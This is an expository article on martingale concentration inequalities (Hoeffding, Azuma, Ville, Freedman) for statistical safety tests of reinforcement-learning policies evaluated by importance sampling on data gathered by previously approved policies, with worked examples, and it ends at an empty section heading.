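# Martingale concentration bounds for safety tests on data collected by previously approved policies

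## How earlier approvals shape the data of the next safety test

Martingale concentration bounds limit how far a sum of random terms can stray from its expected value when each term may depend on the ones before it. The confidence intervals taught in introductory statistics assume that the terms are independent. This difference matters when operators repeatedly update a learning system and run a statistical test before each update. The data for each test come from the version in use, which depends on what the earlier tests approved.

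A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, for example "show a first-time visitor the travel advertisement with probability 0.7 and the insurance advertisement with probability 0.3". The *candidate policy* is the one being tested before deployment. The *behavior policy* for a piece of data is the policy that was running when the data came in. A *trajectory* is one complete run of a policy with its situations, actions and rewards or costs, such as one visitor's page views, the advertisements on those pages and the visitor's clicks. A *safety test* on performance approves a candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a limit. For a cost such as harm, an upper confidence bound has to stay under the limit.

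### The approval loop

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, wrote the cycle of testing and deployment down as an algorithm, which they named Daedalus. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Daedalus keeps a list of approved policies. At the start the list holds only the policy already in service, and the algorithm then repeats five steps:

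1. Run the listed policy with the highest predicted performance and record a preset number of trajectories.
2. Put a fifth of them into a training set and the rest into a test set.
3. Search the training set for a single candidate.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
5. If the bound reaches the limit, and the candidate's predicted performance beats that of every listed policy, add the candidate to the list and empty the test set.

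While the original policy runs, the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution. This ends with the first approval, because the new policy was deployed because of the particular numbers in the first test set. If those numbers had been slightly less favorable, the old policy would have stayed in service and produced different data. A rejection also makes later data depend on the test data, since they are why the old policy keeps running. Thomas and colleagues diagram these influences with an arrow from each test result to the policy that collects the next batch.

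Other researchers have studied the same arrangement in a simpler setting, the contextual bandit, where each trajectory is one situation, one action and one reward. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) studies systems that hold their policy fixed for a whole batch and then update it from past data, a common practice in online advertising. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers "gated deployment", a version without fixed batches in which an operator watches the evidence as it accumulates and switches to a new policy once they are confident enough that it is better.

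### Weighting old trajectories

A candidate has usually never run, so the test must evaluate it on trajectories from other policies. The standard method is importance sampling. A trajectory's *importance weight* is the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the behavior policy. Suppose a clinic gives a new drug to one patient in five, and the candidate would give it to everyone. A treated patient then has a weight of 5, because they also represent four similar patients who received something else, and an untreated patient has a weight of zero.

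When a trajectory contains several actions, the weight is the product of the ratios for the separate steps. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, multiply this weight by the trajectory's return, which is its total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $\pi$ for the candidate, $b_i$ for the behavior policy of trajectory $i$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the situation and action at step $t$, and $g(\tau_i)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau_i$. The importance-weighted return is

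$$X_i = g(\tau_i)\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b_i(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

For a test of harm, $g$ measures the harm in the trajectory instead of the reward, and nothing else in the formula changes.

### Why the weighted returns keep the right mean

The *history* is everything observed before a given sample. Before the third trajectory, the history is the first two trajectories and any test results the operator has computed from them. Mathematicians call the growing sequence of histories a filtration. A quantity is *predictable* if the history before each sample fully determines the quantity's value for that sample. The rule "run whichever policy passed last week's test" yields a predictable behavior policy, because the test result is already in the log on Monday morning. A policy that someone picks in the evening, after seeing how the day's visitors responded, is not predictable for that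 day's data.

Now take trajectory $i$ and condition on the history $H_{i-1}$. If the behavior policy is predictable, $b_i$ is at this point an ordinary fixed policy, however the loop arrived at it. The probability of any trajectory $\tau$ splits into two factors. One of them, $p(\tau)$, belongs to the environment and collects the chances of the starting situation, of the later situations and of the rewards. The other is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory; write $b_i(\tau)$ for this product under the behavior policy and $\pi(\tau)$ for the same product under the candidate. Then

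$$E[X_i \mid H_{i-1}] = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,b_i(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{b_i(\tau)}\,g(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)\,g(\tau) = v(\pi),$$

where $v(\pi)$ is the candidate's true value, the average return it would earn if it ran. The behavior policy cancels. It can change from one trajectory to the next, for any reason that lies in the past, and the conditional mean stays where it was.

The difference $D_i = X_i - v(\pi)$ is therefore a *martingale difference*, a random term whose expected value, given the history, is zero. A gambler's gain on one toss of a fair coin is also a martingale difference, even if she sets her stake after studying the earlier tosses. The $X_i$ are neither independent nor identically distributed, since $b_i$ determines how large the weights can get and how often they are zero, and $b_i$ depends on earlier results. If the number of trajectories is fixed in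 advance, the average of the $X_i$ still has expected value $v(\pi)$. And if the variances are finite, different $D_i$ are uncorrelated, because an earlier $D_i$ is already known when trajectory $j$ is collected, and a known number times a term with conditional mean zero still has conditional mean zero. The variance of the sum is thus the sum of the variances, as under independence.

Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, proved the statement about the mean for an algorithm that keeps adjusting its behavior policy to make the estimate more precise. They write the expectation as nested sums, one per trajectory. The innermost sum equals the candidate's value whatever happened earlier, so it factors out, and the remaining probabilities add up to one. They warn that Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for independent bounded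 terms, does not apply directly to such estimates, but conjecture that it still holds. The martingale-difference property is the natural way to settle this, because tail bounds for martingales, known since the 1960s, require only a zero conditional mean and some control over the size of the terms. Kato and Kaneko state explicitly that, for batch updates, their weighted terms minus the true value form a martingale difference sequence across all the batches.

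### What the calculation needs

Computing the ratio requires the behavior policy's action probabilities, which an operator has if the system logged them. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) relies on these known probabilities for the validity of its confidence bounds. Its estimator also uses a model to predict rewards, but a poor model reduces only precision, not validity. If the probabilities weren't logged, they have to be estimated, and the terms in the ratio no longer cancel exactly. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) found that estimating the behavior policy from the history lowers the variance of the estimate in large samples but raises its bias in finite ones. This trade-off can be good for a point estimate, but it is worse for a safety test with a stated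 error rate, because the test has to hold at the actual sample size.

The behavior policy must also cover the candidate, giving positive probability to every action the candidate might take. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that this excludes logs from upper-confidence-bound algorithms, a family of bandit methods that always take the action with the most optimistic estimate, without randomizing. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, qualifies if one can compute those probabilities. Approving a new policy can reduce coverage, because that policy may stop taking actions that a later candidate would reintroduce.

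Missing coverage biases the estimate downward when returns are nonnegative, because trajectories that the behavior policy could never produce contribute nothing to the sum. For rewards this error is conservative, and Thomas and colleagues show in their paper on evaluation that their lower bound remains valid without the coverage assumption. When the estimate measures harm, however, the candidate looks safer than it is, because the harm from actions that no behavior policy ever tried enters the average as zero.

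The operator must have fixed the candidate before collecting the trajectories used in the test, but the candidate may depend on anything earlier. For example, if the operator finds a candidate by searching January's log and tests it only on February's trajectories, one can condition on January's log and repeat the calculation from there.

Finally, the environment must stay the same, so that one $p(\tau)$ applies to every trajectory and to the later deployment. Thomas and colleagues say that Daedalus's guarantees are only approximate where this fails, and that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily because the audience shifts. Conditions can drift on their own, as demand does with the seasons, or they can respond to the system's earlier actions, as when customers learn to ignore an advertisement they have seen too often. The methods of Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow drift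 by replacing the constant $v(\pi)$ with a value that varies over time, but they exclude responses to earlier actions. If conditions do respond, the bounds still cover a well-defined quantity, the candidate's value after the particular actions the old policies took. That is hardly what an operator wants to know, because the candidate would have acted differently from the start.

### Four routes from past data into a test

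Past data can affect a safety test through the behavior policy, the sample size, the estimator and the candidate. The cancellation above deals only with the behavior policy.

An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee when the results so far decide when to stop collecting data. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe an operator who computes such an interval, finds it inconclusive and collects more data, so that the sample size depends on the data. A fair coin shows how stopping this way can bias an average even though each toss has the right mean. If we stop after one toss when it lands heads, and otherwise toss once more, the expected share of heads is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.625$ rather than $0.5$.

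Earlier data can affect the estimator through quantities in its formula that are computed from data. This can be harmless, as in Molitor's estimator, where the reward model for each sample uses only the samples before it. The model is therefore predictable, and the conditional mean is unaffected. In some experiments, Hanna and colleagues fitted a model to all trajectories, including those in the final estimate, and they acknowledge that this more accurate model voids the theoretical guarantee. The evaluation paper by Thomas and colleagues handles a similar problem more cleanly. Their bound cuts off very large weighted returns at a threshold that, according to the theorem, must not depend on those returns, so they choose it on a separate twentieth of the data. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the importance weights instead of the sample count, is harder to handle because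 each trajectory's weight changes the contribution of all the others.

The remaining way for dependence to enter the test is through the choice of candidate policy. If the search for a candidate uses the test data, $\pi$ is no longer a constant in the sum, and the search selects a policy partly because this sample overstates its performance. Daedalus empties its test set after each approval for this reason. Daedalus2, a variant in the same paper, keeps the old test data, which gives larger samples but introduces some bias.

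It is useful to keep the routes apart because their errors can have different signs. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) examines the plain average reward of an action when an algorithm adapts to the data it collects. Sampling an action more often when it looks good tends to push its average down, while stopping at a favorable moment, or reporting the action that came out best, tends to push the average up. A companion work, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), distinguishes adaptive sampling, stopping, choosing and "rewinding", which means analyzing the data as they stood at some earlier time. The list omits the estimator because the work considers only the sample mean.

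### A two-round example

A small case makes the cancellation visible. Some action A causes harm with probability 1/2, and the candidate is the policy that always takes A, so its true harm rate is 0.5. There are two rounds. In round 1 the system tries A with probability 1/2. What it does in round 2 depends on one of two rules:

- Under rule R (retest), the system tries A with probability 0.9 if it tried A in round 1 and harm followed, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.
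- Under rule W (withdraw), the two numbers trade places: 0.1 after a harmful trial of A, and 0.9 otherwise.

Rule R is like what an engineer does to reproduce a fault, and rule W is like removing a feature after a complaint. Both make the behavior policy of round 2 predictable. Earlier results cannot affect the test through the other three routes, because the number of rounds, the candidate and the formula are fixed in advance.

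If the system tries A in a round and harm follows, the weighted harm $X_i$ is 1 divided by the probability of trying A in that round. Otherwise it is zero. In round 1, $X_1$ equals 2 with probability 1/4, so its mean is 0.5. Under rule R, after a harmful first round, $X_2$ equals $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. After any other first round, $X_2$ equals 10 with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. These two distributions differ, so $X_2$ depends on $X_1$, but both have mean 0.5. Rule W swaps which distribution follows a harmful first round.

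The table lists every result. "Harm" means that the system tried A and harm followed, and "none" covers everything else.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability under R | Average of $X_1$ and $X_2$ under R | Probability under W | Average of $X_1$ and $X_2$ under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | harm | 0.1125 | 1.56 | 0.0125 | 6 |
| harm | none | 0.1375 | 1 | 0.2375 | 1 |
| none | harm | 0.0375 | 5 | 0.3375 | 0.56 |
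| none | none | 0.7125 | 0 | 0.4125 | 0 |

Multiplying each average by its probability and summing, with the unrounded values 14/9 and 5/9 in place of 1.56 and 0.56, gives $0.175 + 0.1375 + 0.1875 + 0 = 0.5$ under rule R and $0.075 + 0.2375 + 0.1875 + 0 = 0.5$ under rule W. The estimate is unbiased under both rules, although they respond to the same event in opposite ways.

An unbiased estimate can still mislead in a single run. Under rule R, the average is zero in about 71 runs out of 100, even though the action does harm half the time. Rare runs in which the average jumps to 5 offset these zeros. The variance of the average is about 1.10 under rule R and 0.54 under rule W. A safety test therefore needs a limit on how far the average can be from its mean. Unlike the mean, that distance depends on how earlier results affected data collection.

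## Concentration bounds for martingales, 1939 to 1975

Let $S_n = D_1 + \dots + D_n$ be the sum of the martingale differences. The average of the weighted returns equals the candidate's true value plus $S_n/n$. A performance test errs when $S_n$ is large and positive, because the candidate then looks better than it is, and a test of harm errs when $S_n$ is large and negative. Between 1939 and 1975, mathematicians found bounds on the probability of such deviations that do not require the terms to be independent. The bounds place different conditions on the size of the terms but have the same proof.

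### The exponential supermartingale

The proof uses Markov's inequality. If a nonnegative random quantity has a mean of at most 1, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise these cases alone would push the mean above 1. The sum $S_n$ can be negative, so we apply the inequality to $e^{\lambda S_n}$ for some fixed $\lambda > 0$, which is always positive and is large exactly when $S_n$ is large. Its mean usually grows with $n$, so a correction is needed to bring the mean back to 1.

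Suppose that for each trajectory there is a predictable number $c_i$ with

$$E[e^{\lambda D_i} \mid H_{i-1}] \le e^{c_i}.$$

Put $L_0 = 1$ and $L_n = \exp(\lambda S_n - c_1 - \dots - c_n)$. Given the history before trajectory $n$, everything in $L_n$ is a known number except $e^{\lambda D_n}$, and so

$$E[L_n \mid H_{n-1}] = L_{n-1}\, e^{-c_n}\, E[e^{\lambda D_n} \mid H_{n-1}] \le L_{n-1}.$$

A *supermartingale* is a process whose expected next value, given the history, is no larger than its present value. Applying the inequality again to $L_{n-1}$, then to $L_{n-2}$ and so on down to $L_0$ shows that $L_n$ has a mean of at most 1. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states this step as a lemma that a product of nonnegative factors is a supermartingale if each factor has a conditional mean of at most 1. If the factors were independent, the mean of their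 product would equal the product of their means. The martingale proof instead removes the latest factor at each step, so the factors can depend on one another.

For a sample size $n$ chosen in advance, Markov's inequality gives $P(L_n \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$. Jean Ville proved something stronger in 1939:

$$P(L_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

The proof freezes the process at its value when it first reaches $1/\alpha$. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, so its mean at any time $N$ is at most 1. Its value is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run that has reached the threshold by time $N$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching the threshold by then is at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $N$. *SCARCE* (2026), a work on rare events, gives the full argument. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*,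 trace the inequality to page 101 of Ville's work and add that it is commonly credited to Joseph Doob, who acknowledged Ville's priority. One can read $L_n$ as the capital of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse, and much later work on betting takes this reading literally.

In a safety test, Markov's inequality is enough when past data affect only the behavior policy. Ville's inequality also allows the sample size to depend on the data. Both require the operator to fix $\lambda$ and the candidate before the first trajectory of the test.

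### Hoeffding's bound and its martingale version

What remains is to find the correction $c_i$. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 paper on sums of bounded random variables provides it for terms that lie in an interval. If $Y$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of width $c$, then

$$E[e^{\lambda Y}] \le e^{\lambda^2 c^2/8}.$$

One proof uses the function $\psi(\lambda) = \ln E[e^{\lambda Y}]$. At $\lambda = 0$, both $\psi$ and its first derivative are zero. Its second derivative at $\lambda$ is the variance of $Y$ after the probability of each outcome is reweighted by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda Y}$. After reweighting, $Y$ still lies in the same interval of width $c$, so its variance is at most $c^2/4$, the variance of a fair coin toss between the two endpoints. Integrating this bound twice gives $\psi(\lambda) \le \lambda^2 c^2/8$.

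Nothing changes if one conditions on the history first. For differences $D_i$ in intervals of fixed widths $c_i$, the correction is $\lambda^2 c_i^2/8$. Whenever $S_n \ge t$, the supermartingale is at least $\exp(\lambda t - \lambda^2 \sum c_i^2/8)$, and Markov's inequality gives

$$P(S_n \ge t) \le \exp\Big(-\lambda t + \frac{\lambda^2}{8}\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2\Big).$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = 4t/\sum c_i^2$, which leads to

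$$P(S_n \ge t) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\Big).$$

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has exactly this formula for independent variables. If the weighted returns lie in $[0, b]$, each $D_i$ lies in $[-v(\pi),\, b - v(\pi)]$, an interval of width $b$. For a fixed $n$, the average $\bar X_n$ of the weighted returns therefore satisfies

$$P(\bar X_n - v(\pi) \ge \varepsilon) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{b^2}\Big),$$

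whether one policy collected all the data or each trajectory came from a different approved policy. An operator who applied the textbook formula to such data, with $n$ and $b$ fixed beforehand, computed a valid bound even though the textbook proof did not cover the case. This also settles the conjecture of Hanna and colleagues, as long as one $b$ covers every behavior policy that their algorithm might reach. With error probability $\alpha$, the radius, meaning the distance between the average and the confidence bound, is

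$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding knew that the argument extends to martingales. Howard and colleagues point to pages 17 and 18 of his paper, where he also considered bounds that hold at all times up to a horizon $N$. These follow from the same supermartingale. The sum of the $c_i^2$ never decreases, so if $S_n \ge t$ at any $n \le N$, then $L_n$ is at least the threshold used for time $N$. Ville's inequality therefore gives the same bound on the probability that $S_n$ reaches $t$ at any time up to $N$ as on the probability that $S_N \ge t$, so an operator can check the data after every trajectory. But $t$ is a limit on the sum, so the radius for the average at time $N/2$ is twice the radius at time $N$.

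According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

The intervals may also depend on the history, as long as their widths are fixed. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) proves the inequality in this form. This form is useful when conditions drift and the candidate's value changes from one trajectory to the next. The differences then lie in shifting intervals of width $b$, and the bound applies to the average of the changing values.

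A minimum amount of random exploration is the easiest way to guarantee a fixed $b$. In *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions*, Majzoubi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study a system that picks a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose. After each round it retrains its policy on all earlier data. With probability $\epsilon$ it ignores the policy and draws the action uniformly, so the density of every action is at least $\epsilon$. The policies under evaluation spread their choice over an interval of length at least $h$, which limits their density to $1/h$. The importance weight is the ratio of the evaluated policy's density to the system's, so it cannot exceed $1/(h\epsilon)$. With $h = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 20 regardless of how retraining changes the system's policy.

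### How absolute bounds lose a factor of 4

Kazuoki Azuma worked out the martingale case in 1967. Azuma (1967), in *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*, assumes that each difference satisfies $|D_i| \le K_i$. (The weights in the title are fixed coefficients and have nothing to do with importance weights.) On the interval from $-K_i$ to $K_i$, the convex function $e^{\lambda x}$ lies below the straight line through its endpoints, so

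$$e^{\lambda D_i} \le \cosh(\lambda K_i) + \frac{D_i}{K_i}\sinh(\lambda K_i).$$

The last term has conditional mean zero, and $\cosh(\lambda K_i)$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 K_i^2/2}$. Azuma used this to study how weighted sums behave as $n$ goes to infinity. The tail bound that now carries his name follows from it in one more step:

$$P(S_n \ge t) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2\sum_{i=1}^n K_i^2}\Big).$$

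Many papers, including *On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011), state Azuma's inequality in this form. This form is a special case of the formula with widths, because $|D_i| \le K_i$ confines $D_i$ to an interval of width $2K_i$. The two forms agree if the differences are symmetric around zero.

Weighted returns never fall more than $v(\pi) \le 1$ below their mean but can rise almost $b$ above it. A user who knows only that the returns lie in $[0,b]$ has to take $K_i = b$, which allows for deviations in an interval of width $2b$ even though their range has width at most $b$. This shrinks the exponent from $2t^2/(nb^2)$ to $t^2/(2nb^2)$, a factor of 4, so the radius doubles and the operator needs four times as many trajectories for the same precision. Knowing $v(\pi)$ would hardly help. For $b = 20$, the smallest valid absolute bound is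 between 19 and 20, so the exponent would still shrink by a factor of at least 3.6.

### When approvals change the maximum weight

Both formulas treat the ranges as constants, but an approval that changes the behavior policy can also change the largest possible weight. Under rule R in the two-round example, the largest possible weight in round 2 is $10/9$ after a harmful first round and 10 otherwise. If $b_i$ is the upper limit on the weighted return in round $i$, then $\sum b_i^2$ is either about 5.2 or 104, depending on the data.

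The proof of Hoeffding's formula fails if $\sum b_i^2$ is the total of the realized $b_i^2$, added up at the end. The best $\lambda$, $4t/\sum b_i^2$, would then depend on events after the first trajectory, but $L_n$ is a supermartingale only for a $\lambda$ fixed at the start.

A gambler can exploit the gap. She stakes 1 on a fair coin toss and stops if she wins. If she loses, she stakes 20 on one more toss. A bet with stake $s$ has a range of $2s$. With a nominal error rate of 0.70, the formula with realized ranges sets her threshold at $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.7)\sum b_i^2/2}$, which is 0.84 if she wins the first toss and 16.9 if she loses it. Her gain is 1 if she wins the first toss and 19 if she loses it but wins the second. She therefore passes the threshold with probability $1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75$, which is above the nominal rate of 0.70.

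The same trick works at an error rate of 0.05 but takes longer. Seven wins in a row at equal stakes are then enough to pass. If she multiplies the stake by 20 after each failed series of seven tosses and stops after a successful one, she passes with probability 5.3 percent within seven series and about 54 percent within a hundred. Hoeffding's bound is looser for weighted returns than for coin bets, because the variance of the returns at large weights is far below the worst case in his proof. A test that uses realized ranges might therefore keep its error rate in practice, but no proof guarantees it.

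What does hold is a bound on a joint event. For predictable ranges and any $v$ fixed in advance,

$$P\Big(S_n \ge t \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i=1}^n b_i^2 \le v\Big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{v}\Big).$$

The proof uses the constant $\lambda = 4t/v$. If both conditions hold, $L_n$ is at least $\exp(\lambda t - \lambda^2 v/8) = \exp(2t^2/v)$, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound.

The test must not approve a policy if the sum of squared ranges exceeds $v$, however good the average looks. Since $b_i$ is predictable, the operator can see before each trajectory whether it would push the sum above $v$, and stop in time. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) mentions such a cut-off as the usual reason for working with predictable ranges. By Ville's inequality, the bound remains valid at the stopping point.

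A single budget can be wasteful if nobody knows which policies will be approved. The operator can then prepare several budgets and divide the error probability among them. Suppose $n = 2000$ and the maximum weights range from 1 to 20, so that $\sum b_i^2$ lies between 2,000 and 800,000. Nine budgets, each twice the one before, cover this range. If the operator divides an error probability of 0.05 equally among them, the radius is at most 1.9 times the one from the unjustified formula.

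Another solution is to divide each difference $D_i$ by its range $b_i$ before summing. The quotients are still martingale differences, and each lies in an interval of width 1, so no budget is needed. The resulting estimate of $v(\pi)$ is an average in which trajectories with a large maximum weight count for less.

### Freedman's inequality

Hoeffding's correction is large whenever a large value is possible, even if it almost never occurs, as is often the case with importance weights. David Freedman's inequality replaces most of the dependence on the range with the *conditional variance* $\sigma_i^2 = E[D_i^2 \mid H_{i-1}]$, the variance of the next term given the history. Let $V_n = \sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$. *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales* (Freedman, 1975) treats this sum as an intrinsic clock that runs faster when the terms are noisier. Measured by this clock, a martingale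 with bounded steps reaches a given height at nearly the same times as Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Under rule R, $V_2$ is about 1.1 if the first round was harmful and 5.5 otherwise.

In its most common form the inequality reads as follows. If $D_i \le M$ for every $i$, then for any $t$ and $v$ fixed in advance,

$$P(S_n \ge t \text{ and } V_n \le v \text{ for some } n) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2(v + Mt/3)}\Big).$$

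For the derivation we again need a correction $c_i$. The function $(e^x - 1 - x)/x^2$ increases with $x$. Since $\lambda D_i \le \lambda M$, it follows that

$$e^{\lambda D_i} \le 1 + \lambda D_i + D_i^2\, g(\lambda), \qquad g(\lambda) = \frac{e^{\lambda M} - 1 - \lambda M}{M^2}.$$

Taking the conditional mean removes the middle term and turns $D_i^2$ into $\sigma_i^2$. As $1 + x \le e^x$, the correction is $c_i = g(\lambda)\sigma_i^2$, and $L_n = \exp(\lambda S_n - g(\lambda)V_n)$ is a supermartingale. At any time when $S_n \ge t$ and $V_n \le v$, it is at least $\exp(\lambda t - g(\lambda)v)$, and Ville's inequality gives

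$$P(S_n \ge t \text{ and } V_n \le v \text{ for some } n) \le \exp(-\lambda t + g(\lambda)v).$$

To bound $g$, we expand $e^x - 1 - x$ as $x^2/2! + x^3/3! + \dots$ and apply $k! \ge 2 \cdot 3^{k-2}$. Summing the resulting geometric series gives $g(\lambda) \le \lambda^2/(2(1 - \lambda M/3))$ for $\lambda M < 3$. Setting $\lambda = t/(v + Mt/3)$ then gives the exponent in the theorem.

Freedman's paper states a slightly different formula, which Howard and colleagues quote for $M = 1$ as $\left(\frac{v}{t+v}\right)^{t+v}e^t$. It comes from minimizing over $\lambda$ without first simplifying $g$. *On a conjecture of Erdős on locally sparse Steiner triple systems* (2018) uses a weaker form with $Mt$ in place of $Mt/3$. *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) lists the bounds side by side and notes that the usual form of Freedman's inequality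 differs from the one in his paper. These differences change the radius by a few percent in the example below, much less than the choice between range and variance does.

### The variance of a weighted return

Write $w(\tau) \le w_{\max}$ for the importance weight of a trajectory. One might expect the mean square of the weighted return $w(\tau)g(\tau)$ to be of the order of $w_{\max}^2$. However, the trajectories with large weights are by construction rare under the behavior policy. One of the two factors $w$ in the square serves to convert the average under the behavior policy into an average under the candidate:

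$$E[X_i^2 \mid H_{i-1}] = E_{b_i}[w^2 g^2] = E_\pi[w\,g^2] \le w_{\max}\,E_\pi[g^2] \le w_{\max}\,v(\pi) \le w_{\max}.$$

Here $E_{b_i}$ and $E_\pi$ are averages over trajectories of the behavior policy $b_i$ and the candidate policy $\pi$. The second-to-last step uses $g^2 \le g$, which holds for $g$ between 0 and 1. Since the variance is no larger than the mean square, $V_n \le n\,w_{\max}$ in every run, so we can drop the condition on $V_n$.

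Take $w_{\max} = 20$, $n = 2000$ and an error probability of 0.05, so that $\ln(1/\alpha) \approx 3.00$. Hoeffding's radius is $20\sqrt{3.00/4000} \approx 0.55$. For Freedman's, put $v = 2000 \cdot 20 = 40{,}000$ and $M = 20$ and solve

$$\frac{t^2}{2(40{,}000 + 20t/3)} = 3.00.$$

The positive solution is $t \approx 510$, and dividing by 2000 gives a radius of about 0.255.

| Bound | What it uses | Radius for the average |
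|---|---|---|
| Azuma, absolute form | $\lvert D_i\rvert \le 20$ | 1.09 |
| Hoeffding, martingale version | interval of width 20 | 0.55 |
| Freedman, weaker form with $Mt$ | variance at most 20, $M = 20$ | 0.277 |
| Freedman, form with $Mt/3$ | variance at most 20, $M = 20$ | 0.255 |

The true value lies between 0 and 1, so the absolute form is almost useless here. With a performance limit of 0.5, a test using Hoeffding's bound approves a candidate only if its average weighted return reaches 1.05, which is higher than any policy's true value. With Freedman's bound, the threshold is about 0.755. The operator would have to collect roughly 9,200 trajectories for Hoeffding's formula to give the same radius as Freedman's.

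The gap widens as the maximum weight grows, because the number of trajectories needed for a given radius rises with $w_{\max}^2$ under Hoeffding's bound but only with $w_{\max}$ under Freedman's. If trajectories have ten steps and the candidate is up to twice as likely as the behavior policy to take each action, the maximum weight is $2^{10} = 1024$. A radius of 0.1 at the same error probability then requires about 157 million trajectories under Hoeffding's bound and about 634,000 under Freedman's.

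### Lower bounds on reward and upper bounds on cost

Freedman's inequality requires only an upper bound on the martingale differences. *A gentle introduction to the differential equation method and dynamic concentration* (2020) stresses this point and adds that the one-step variance is what matters when large steps are rare. Because the condition is one-sided, a safety test can support a tighter bound on harm than on performance from the same data.

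A lower bound on reward can fail if the average is too high, which a single trajectory with a huge weight can cause. The formula accounts for this through $M$, which is close to $w_{\max}$. For an upper bound on cost, the risk is an average that is too low. Weighted costs are never negative, so the differences $v(\pi) - X_i$ are at most $v(\pi) \le 1$, and the term with $M$ hardly matters.

In fact, one can remove it. For $x \ge 0$ we have $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$. Applying this to $x = \lambda X_i$ gives a correction of $\lambda^2 E[X_i^2 \mid H_{i-1}]/2$, and the usual argument leads to

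$$P\Big(S_n \le -t \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i=1}^n E[X_i^2 \mid H_{i-1}] \le q \ \text{ for some } n\Big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2q}\Big).$$

With $w_{\max} = 20$ and $n = 2000$, the radius is 0.245 for cost and 0.255 for reward, nearly the same because the variance dominates both. The asymmetry becomes important when the weights are usually moderate and very rarely huge. Suppose the candidate behaves like the behavior policy except in one situation out of 200, where it always takes an action that the behavior policy takes with probability 1/200. The maximum weight is then 200, but the mean square of a weighted return is at most $0.995 \cdot 1 + 0.005 \cdot 200 \approx 2$. If the operator knows this, 2000 trajectories give a radius of 0.226 for a lower bound on reward and 0.077 for an upper bound on cost.

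A radius of 0.245 is still far too wide for many tests of harm. If the limit is 0.1, a candidate could not pass even with no recorded harm. The intermediate bound $w_{\max}\,v(\pi)$ helps here, because a false approval can occur only if the true harm is at least 0.1. When the true harm is exactly 0.1 and $w_{\max} = 20$, the mean square is at most 2, and the radius shrinks to 0.077. The test may therefore approve whenever the weighted average harm is at most 0.022. Candidates with more true harm have a larger variance, but they also need a larger error to pass. The second effect is stronger, so they pass even less often. By the same reasoning, a performance test with a limit of 0.5 can approve once the average reaches about 0.683 instead of 0.755.

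None of these bounds corrects the downward bias that missing coverage causes in estimates of harm.

### The unknown variance

Freedman's inequality needs an upper limit on $V_n$, which operators rarely know. The conditional variance depends on how often each situation occurs and how returns vary within it. These are properties of the environment that the logged action probabilities don't determine. The limit $n\,w_{\max}$ is always safe, but it can be far too large. In the example with the rare situation, it allows a variance of 200 per trajectory, when the true value is at most 2. The operator could use the smaller number there only because we assumed they knew how often the situation occurs.

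Replacing $V_n$ with the sample variance of the weighted returns would fail here in the most likely case. The behavior policy produces a weight of 200 in one trajectory out of 40,000, so with probability 0.95 a log of 2000 trajectories contains none. All recorded weights are then 0 or 1, and the mean square in the log is at most 1, whereas the true one can be almost 2. The theorem does not cover this substitution, because its proof needs a correction that is known before each trajectory. A test that uses observed variation instead of $V_n$ requires its own inequality, such as an empirical Bernstein bound for independent data or a self-normalized bound for dependent data.

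## Bounds scaled by observed variation, 1970 to 2026

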